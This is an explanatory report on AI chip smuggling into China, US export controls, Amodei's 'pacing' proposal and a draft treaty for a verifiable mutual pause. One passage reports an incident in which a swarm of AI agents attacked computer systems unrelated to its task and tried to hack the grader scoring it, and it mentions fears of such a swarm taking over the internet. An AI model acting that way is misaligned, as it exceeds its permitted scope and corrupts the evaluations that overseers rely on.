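# AI chip smuggling into China and the case for a mutual pause in AI development

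## AI chips, export controls and the idea of a symmetric pause

AI chip smuggling is the movement of controlled AI processors into China without the licence that US law requires. It is both a trade enforcement problem and an obstacle to a symmetric pause, an agreement under which the United States and China would stop, or cap, the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI models on the same terms at the same time. If the two governments signed such an agreement, American companies and the well-known Chinese ones could halt their large training runs while a state-backed Chinese project moved tens of thousands of smuggled chips, which appear in no official inventory, into a single data centre and continued training there. Unless someone found the site, China would keep developing frontier models after the United States had stopped.

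The scenario is hypothetical because there is no agreement to break. How seriously to take it depends on what the chips can do, how many China has and how it got them.

### Chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. The best known are the H100, H200 and B200 from the American company Nvidia. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it in batches and adjusting its internal numbers a little after each one. No single chip can do this in a useful time, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to combine their results before the next batch begins. Chips sit idle while they wait for others to finish, so developers pack them close together and join them with very fast links. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) points out that a training run can also span several data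 centres, though the links between sites are slower and the engineering is harder.

Compute is the usual word for the amount of calculation available to a project or used by it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total in FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from a Washington think tank. One chip would have needed about 318 years. Ten thousand chips, sharing the work perfectly, would have needed less than twelve days. If each chip sustained 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed for 16-bit numbers, the whole run came to:

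2,788,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That figure covers only the final run. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher quoted by CSIS, warns that this is a poor guide to a whole project's cost. The figure also dates from 2024. CSIS cites estimates that the computing resources behind AI were growing about 4.6-fold a year, while better algorithms added a further threefold gain.

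FLOP measure the computation in a training run, while H100-equivalents (H100e) measure a stock of chips, expressing any mixture as the number of H100s with the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a research institute's estimate of smuggled compute, converts chips to H100e by the number of 8-bit operations each performs per second. By this measure, 50,000 chips, most of them B200s, come to about 111,000 H100e, while 400 A100s (the generation before the H100) come to 126. Fifty thousand A100s would therefore amount to less than 16,000 H100e, about a seventh of the newer batch. "Tens of thousands of smuggled chips" can thus describe a very large project or a rather modest one, depending on the model of chip.

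### The US controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. The earliest rounds of controls targeted chip-making equipment and particular companies. In 2019, for example, BIS added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence.

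Controls on advanced chips as a class began on 7 October 2022, restricting sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. The controls covered the A100 and the H100, and officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They had not accounted for the small electrical fuses in Nvidia's chips, which let the company switch off defective parts. According to CSIS's industry sources, Nvidia blew fuses on the A100 to lower its interconnect speed without changing its processing power. The resulting chip, the A800, was legal to sell to China. The H800 was the equivalent version of the H100 and needed some minor re-engineering.

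For about a year, China could legally buy near-equivalents of the best American chips. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023, though some of that was for chips with little use in AI. CSIS cites reporting by *The Information*, a technology news site, that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling during this period because the legal chips were good enough.

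In October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds to cover the A800 and H800. Nvidia then developed the H20, a weaker chip that stayed within the new limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of them, around 220,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which cut off the main legal supply and made smuggling more attractive. It reversed the restriction in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself. According to Tan, Beijing has a wider policy of requiring Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips.

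On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that the US government would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put the decision into effect in January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of export applications. The permission was narrow, because an independent US laboratory has to test the chips before export and the presumption of denial still applies to chips that reach China from a third country or change hands inside it, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The bureau also requires the Chinese buyer to have compliance procedures, including screening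 of its own customers.

In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the licensed chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales later reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the company announced the halt on 17 November 2026, a day after the US government issued new export rules.

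These reversals have left China with a mixed stock of lawful American chips: A100s from before October 2022, A800s and H800s from the year after, H20s, and some H200s. A Chinese data centre full of Nvidia hardware therefore doesn't prove smuggling. An inspector would need to know which chips it holds and when and how each one arrived.

### Four sources of Chinese compute

Legal import is one source of compute for Chinese developers. The others are domestic production, smuggling and remote access.

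Domestic production centres on Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and on the manufacturer SMIC. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 used Chinese chips for training. The count covers only models whose hardware is public, and it dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current use. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards self-sufficiency of over 70 per cent across the chip supply chain by 2028. If that effort comes close to its target, an agreement that tracks only American chips will miss a growing share of the chips China can use for training.

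Smuggling means physically moving controlled chips into China without the required US licence. It usually starts with diversion, in which a company outside China buys the chips legally and someone then redirects them to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. This breaks US law, but Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, which helps explain why resellers there advertise openly enough for journalists to find them. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a wide margin of error.

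With remote access, the chips stay in a data centre outside China and a customer in China rents them over the internet. Tan gives several cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay a cloud company in Japan $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. All of this is legal under current US law, and would be even if the data centres were in the United States. BIS could attach conditions on remote use to its chip export licences, but it has not done so.

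Tan argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That claim applies to today's frontier models. Each Blackwell chip counts for a little over two H100e on Epoch AI's scale, so the same 2,300 chips could in principle repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run, from 2024, in about three and a half weeks. The number of chips a developer needs depends on the model it wants to build, and changes from year to year.

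A pause would affect smuggled chips and remotely accessed chips differently, though public debate often conflates the two. The operator of a rented cluster in Indonesia or Japan is a company outside China, and a government with authority over that company could order it to cut off a customer on the day a pause began. Smuggled chips are already inside China, where no foreign authority can switch them off, and their owners have good reason not to declare them. Epoch AI separates the two because its totals cover only hardware that has physically entered China.

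### Pausing and pacing

In a unilateral pause, one country halts AI development while the other continues. The country that pauses loses some of its lead, the time by which its best models are ahead of the other's. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a debate among researchers and campaigners in 2023, gives an example. If the West is on the verge of building dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West can pause for just under two years, spend the time on safety research and still get there first. The post acknowledges the difficulty that nobody may know when that point has come or how long the lead really is.

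If both countries pause, how long the pause can last depends on compliance rather than on the size of the lead. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed on how a pause would work. Governments would ban models above some level of training compute, such as the amount used for OpenAI's GPT-4, enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and refuse to export those chips to countries that did not join. Smuggling weakens both the monitoring and the export ban, because a smuggled chip has already evaded the ban and is unlikely to be on any monitor's list.

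The idea of pausing AI development first drew wide attention in 2023, when thousands of scientists and business people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop for six months. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Trump, Chinese state media and European governments all rejected the proposal within days.

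Amodei proposed "pacing" frontier development, which means slowing it without stopping it, rather than a pause. Pacing "does not mean halting model training", he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. As one such step, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

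Pacing, like a pause, can be one-sided or mutual. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues for mutual pacing and expects China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. In his essay, Amodei made a less even-handed proposal, combining a slowdown with a call for the US government to sell China no powerful AI chips and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry responded by calling the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI".

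Amodei has argued against a full pause but supported joining a global one that can be verified. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On 6 December he wrote that the US industry should not pause alone but should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), though he considered such a pause very unlikely. The two statements are consistent if verification is the deciding condition, since China would not get ahead during a pause it verifiably kept. But verifying a halt in training requires some idea of where the chips are, and smuggled chips are the hardest to locate.

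There are three positions on this difficulty. Amodei and those who agree with him think the United States can safely slow down only if it cuts off China's supply of chips. Supporters of a mutual halt think it can work if both countries' chips are counted, including those smuggled into China. Critics of tighter controls argue either that the controls fail because they push China to build its own chips, or that they make an agreement harder because they persuade Beijing that the real aim is to hold China back.

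## The view that the United States can slow down only if China's chip supply is cut

Dario Amodei wants American AI companies to slow down and the US government to stop chips reaching China, and he presents these as parts of one plan. He argues that American companies can take longer over each model as long as China has too little compute to overtake them. On this view, every smuggled chip reduces the time available for safety work in the United States. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank, also concludes that the government should stop chips reaching China, but his reason is national security.

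### Amodei's three steps

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" scoring them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

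He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are good research subjects, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The United States would therefore need a lead over China large enough to cover that delay, but not a permanent one.

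The plan begins with outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Each frontier company would give them the kind of access an employee has, so they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

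Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. They could do this at a Chinese company that let them in, but not at a site the Chinese government had kept secret. In his summary of the third step, he mentions neither the danger of secret sites nor the possibility that China might gather smuggled chips in one national project.

His chip proposals aim to restrict China's total supply. Besides the measures against chip sales, smuggling and remote access, he wants the United States to stop selling China chipmaking equipment, as Stan reported. He believes a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If governments and companies carry out the measures well, he expects them to widen the American lead significantly over the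 next three to five years, in a passage quoted by People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Chinese state media report. He also writes that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation. Beijing regards this combination of restrictions and calls for cooperation as containment.

### The November sequel and the December post

In the sequel, Amodei restates the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also proposes legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. He opposes a halt, but the law would slow frontier development generally and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI. He wants chip controls as well, partly because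 an American speed limit would not apply to laboratories in China.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. He also thinks that the benefits of AI are great and that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts his optimism about how AI will turn out more than he argues for it.

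Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported the statement of 6 December as conditional support for a pause. According to AsiaOne, Amodei made the statement in a post on X. He added in the post that a global pause was especially unlikely to stay in place for an extended period, "but we should try".

Most of the post described an outcome he considers more realistic, a global slowdown with several causes. International Business Times quotes the passage at length. Democracies would regulate their own companies. Chip controls, better security at AI laboratories and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) would slow China enough that "we can afford the pacing in democracies". China would also slow down somewhat on its own, because the Communist Party would see AI as a political threat, as it once saw the country's technology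 industry. The two governments might negotiate limited restraints, such as hotlines for reporting incidents and a ban on the most horrific military uses of AI.

News reports differ on what a pause would add to this. AsiaOne wrote that Amodei expects a global pause to give researchers at least an extra year or two. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) says the year or two would come from the broader slowdown, in an optimistic scenario. The EconoTimes version is closer to the September essay, in which he hoped to gain the same amount of time by slowing down without halting. If EconoTimes is right, Amodei thinks a slowdown can provide much of the benefit of a pause without anyone having to verify a pause.

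Verification only partly reconciles the November and December statements. Verification would remove the worry about authoritarian states, but a pause would still delay the benefits of AI, and would be less necessary if companies can build AI safely without one. Perhaps the November sentence was only about pauses that leave China free to continue. If not, Amodei has become more willing to accept the delay.

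### McGuire on chip flows

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) argues that the most important aim of that week's hearings was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, because the damage to US national security depends on the number. Huang did not provide it. The day before he testified, the National Security Agency and major technology companies had urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI were putting existing systems at risk. McGuire and others treat chip shipments as a security matter because of AI abilities like these.

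Senators repeatedly asked Huang about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. McGuire, citing *The New York Times*, writes that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singapore company. Three weeks before the ownership change, the Commerce Department had blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then committed to being its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, which sellers could supply without a licence because the company was Singaporean on paper.

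Huang testified that he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not be held accountable for where Nvidia's customers resold them. Investigators have not yet determined whether Nvidia knew of any diversion or knew that Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company. McGuire thinks the hearings pointed to a massive compliance failure at Nvidia either way, and he sees this as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. He wants investigators to establish exactly how many chips went to which data centres, information that anyone trying to verify a pause would also need.

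McGuire welcomes the export rules of 16 November 2026, which require a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rules also bar China from renting large quantities of chips that it may not buy, so large-scale remote access of the kind Tan described as legal is now restricted. McGuire points out that companies can still sell AI chips without a licence to Chinese firms located in the United States. He expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten the controls on chip-making equipment.

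### The argument in four claims

Put together, the case for closing the leaks first runs as follows:

1. A country that is ahead in AI can slow down for a while without being overtaken. This is mostly arithmetic, though the length of time depends on the size of the lead and the speed of the rival, which are empirical.
2. The American lead rests on having more compute than China. This is empirical.
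3. Smuggling and other leaks give China compute it could not otherwise get, and so shorten the lead. This is empirical too.
4. The United States should therefore close the leaks before it slows down. This is the conclusion, and it also depends on a judgement that falling behind China would be worse than carrying on at full speed.

If the United States had a six-month lead and halved its rate of progress while China continued at full speed, China would catch up after a year. If a chip shortage halved China's rate too, the gap in capability would not close. Controls could therefore let democracies "afford" to slow down, in Amodei's word.

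A government could also use the lead it gains from chip controls to go faster. ABC News reported that President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei wants to slow American companies and widen the American lead, which is possible only if the controls slow China more than the new rules slow the United States.

The evidence that the American lead depends on compute comes largely from people who favour controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that whether Chinese companies could keep making near-frontier models depended on whether they could get chips at a much larger scale. Written answers from a June 2025 House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025) cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as acknowledging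 that chips hold China back. According to the same answers, Chinese laboratories need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to reach the same capabilities. That gap would make a chip shortage more damaging, but it would also mean that each smuggled chip achieves less in China than it would in the United States.

Some Chinese models are by some measures as capable as the best American ones despite years of chip controls, according to ABC News, so chips are clearly not the only factor. Amodei allows for this in his plan, which also includes stopping distillation and improving security at AI laboratories. In September 2026 US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique.

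Smuggled chips could matter more during a pause than they do in today's race. Distillation helps a developer catch up with a stronger model, but once American companies stopped, there would be no newer American models to copy. A Chinese developer that wanted to go further would have to rely on its own research and compute.

How much smuggled chips shorten the US lead is much less certain. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, but the estimate doesn't cover how much of that compute goes into training frontier models. The chips would have a much smaller effect if many companies used them to serve customers than if they were all used for one large training run.

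The weakest part of the conclusion is the claim that the leaks must be closed first. Amodei writes that his steps need not come strictly in order, and Anthropic has begun to slow down while the leaks remain open. It has introduced its 14-day wait and, according to EconoTimes, delayed its next frontier pretraining run (the long first stage of training) until at least January 2027. Small delays are evidently possible now. The argument for closing the leaks first is more convincing for a slowdown of a year or two, which could use up the whole US lead.

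In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he questions why falling behind would be so dangerous. He calls Amodei's claim "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it has to be, and how a slightly better model leads to military domination. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. If a small Chinese lead would do little harm, the United States could accept a greater risk of leaks to slow down sooner.

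Salib instead wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade so that China agrees to a mutual slowdown. Such a threat works only if the United States is prepared to lift the pressure once China agrees, whereas Amodei wants to keep the chip controls in place while the two countries coordinate.

### Whether Anthropic gains

Critics in both countries say the plan would suit Anthropic's business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. In a newsletter published the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argued that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and noted that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay the share sale. The sale went ahead in November. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the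 Global Times, in the report carried by People's Daily Online, that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models and wants restrictions to protect its advantage. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

In July, Amodei denied that Anthropic had lobbied for a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). In an earlier company statement, he wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales of its services to companies under Chinese control. In the November essay, he says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for its mission.

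This answers only part of the charge. Anthropic loses money by refusing Chinese customers, but cutting China's chip supply costs Nvidia the sales and leaves Anthropic's Chinese competitors short of compute. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, but it doesn't settle whether the lead depends on compute or how much smuggling shortens it.

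## The view that a mutual halt can work if both sides' chips are counted

Supporters of a mutual halt see smuggling as a reason for an agreement. A Chinese company with smuggled chips doesn't have to report them to the United States, and American officials have no right to inspect its data centre. A treaty could require such reports and allow inspections.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan of this kind, including the full text of a draft agreement. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers could build it safely, which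 might take decades. The authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They accept that their plan gives up the US lead and that neither government was ready to sign it in 2025, and they describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

### Limits on training

The draft limits training runs by their total FLOP. Developers could do any run up to 10²² FLOP without permission, but would need it for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For these runs, their government would give the coalition's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the run's size, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Developers could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities.

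The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Many of those models already exceed the main limit, and people can freely download some of them, so the lower limit is meant only to prevent large modifications.

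These limits are well below the computation used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the main limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and because better algorithms let developers achieve about three times as much each year with the same computation. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods and AI chips. Other proposals are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, including one that sets its ban at 10²⁵ FLOP and two that set it at 10²⁷.

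Companies could keep running their existing models. In 2025 the authors thought this was acceptable because those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. They warned that if developers trained a model that could, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive checks. If Amodei is right that AI is now drastically speeding up its own development, limits on training are no longer enough, because a hidden data centre could advance AI research just by running existing models.

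### Registering and monitoring chips

Inspectors cannot enforce a FLOP limit on computers they don't know about. The draft therefore requires countries to place every cluster of more than 16 H100e in a declared facility and open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, but a company could exceed the threshold with a single server of eight B200s. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over any network.

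The authors chose 16 partly because of how long such a cluster would take to reach the training ban. They assume that each H100 works with 8-bit numbers at half its rated speed, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years

Larger clusters would get there much faster, so the proposed timetable starts with them.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
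|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the very largest clusters, the deadline comes at about the time a cluster training since the first day would reach the ban's threshold. The treaty text is stricter than this timetable and gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate all their covered clusters.

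Under the proposal, governments would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect. It also outlines gradual political steps towards the agreement. The two governments might begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could then exchange confidential information each year about the location and capacity of their data centres, and test ways of monitoring chips before agreeing to binding limits.

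Once the agreement was in force, each government would search its own territory, using compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with people who build data centres. Foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies would check the results. The register would list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in each cluster, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible and achievable in under a year.

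Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely. Inspectors would work on site, using tamper-proof cameras and measuring power use and network traffic. Training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so operators could also install cables that are too slow for training but fast enough to run finished models. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

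Chips could also disappear after registration. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) discusses diversion from data centres or in transit, and false reports that chips have been destroyed. Under the draft, owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction.

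The draft forbade training a model over ordinary internet connections with thousands of chips spread across many small sites, but its original definition of a cluster gave inspectors little chance of noticing. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit, so that any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, has to be registered whatever its speed. MIRI's simulations suggest that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and means that a cheat needs five times as many sites.

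### New chips and the end of most export controls

The coalition would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to produce them. Any factory the coalition could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The same rules would apply to China's emerging domestic industry, so the count would have to include Huawei's chips as well as smuggled Nvidia chips.

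Under the draft, export controls would by default allow chip sales between members and block sales to anyone else. A Chinese company could legally buy Nvidia's best chips as long as they went into a monitored facility. That would remove most of the current reasons for smuggling, and anyone who still smuggled chips would probably want to hide them from inspectors.

The authors are more cautious about chipmaking equipment, since a country might join the coalition, build up its factories and then leave. Sales of this equipment would need the consent of the coalition's Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. Washington could therefore still block the equipment sales that Amodei wants to stop, but it could not easily keep his ban on powerful chips.

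### Cheating, leaving and staying out

A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a country was developing superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb that country's hardware.

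The inspection clause has a serious weakness: the council acts only by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. A veto would alarm the other side without revealing what was in the building. MIRI later said either country could carry out challenge inspections on suspicion, but the treaty text does not give them that right.

A member could still take protective action without the council's approval, and the council would review it afterwards. The proposal's main precedents are sanctions, a cyberattack and airstrikes against Iran's nuclear programme, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do, so a threat to bomb a data centre in either would be much less believable. Changing the inspection clause so that neither country could veto a visit to its own territory would probably do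 more to deter cheating.

A country outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. The coalition could also stop it from renting chips, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force against a dangerous project. In a post, MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from such countries and giving those that join access to the coalition's computers. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the resulting sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.

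### Declaring smuggled chips

The draft neither pardons nor punishes owners of smuggled chips. The authors estimated that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and they want police and intelligence agencies to monitor the black market. But the register would record each chip's type and location, not how it got there. On a plain reading, a Chinese company could declare its smuggled chips and keep using them under supervision.

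It is less clear whether the company would take the risk. The danger would come mainly from the United States, since China does not prohibit the sale of export-controlled chips. The draft requires the technical body to give both governments all its information, including the registers, and serial numbers could show American investigators which customer originally bought the chips. The draft does not stop the United States from using that information to prosecute suppliers or put the Chinese company on the Entity List. A company that depends on American technology might prefer to keep quiet.

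An amnesty could change that calculation. The draft's closest equivalent is its storage and compensation programmes, in which governments could buy chips outright or let owners keep them in monitored facilities, perhaps with subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips to prevent secret repairs. A full amnesty would add an American promise not to penalise owners for chips they declared. It would have to exclude chips that arrived in China after a fixed date, preferably one earlier than the public announcement. Otherwise, news of the negotiations could start a rush to smuggle in more.

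A cloud company that bought smuggled chips to serve customers would then have little to lose by declaring them, and it would risk its whole business if it hid them. If most such companies declared their chips, inspectors could concentrate on fewer missing chips, whose owners would be more likely to have something else to hide. American officials would have to accept that buyers kept the benefit of an illegal trade, but they could still use evidence from outside the register to prosecute the exporters.

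An amnesty would have little effect on a secret government project. Beijing would not be hiding such a project for fear of American export law, so a promise of immunity would give it no reason to declare the chips.

### What if a country declares only some of its chips?

Suppose that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e, Epoch AI's central estimate, and that China declared 560,000 of them. The estimate is too uncertain for American analysts to tell from the declared total that any were missing. The other 100,000 H100e could exceed the draft's training limit in under three hours. Even 1,000 H100e could do so in 12 days, so a count of the smuggled chips could be more than 99.8 per cent complete and still miss enough for a banned run.

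This is partly because the limit is low. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not produce a model beyond the present frontier unless the developer had much better algorithms. If the ban began at 10²⁷ FLOP, as in two of the other proposals, 1,000 H100e would take about 32 years to reach it, and 100,000 would take almost four months. A higher limit makes small errors in the count less important, but it also lets every developer legally train much larger models.

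*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats finding undeclared clusters as a separate task from checking how countries use declared ones. Even good monitoring of declared chips leaves undeclared chips uncounted. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

Scher and colleagues accept much of the objection. They expect each government to assume the other is hiding chips, and they name covert state projects inside member countries as one way the agreement could fail. In 2025 they thought large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, which was one of their reasons for acting early. They reply to the objection that a cheat would have to get past several different checks at once.

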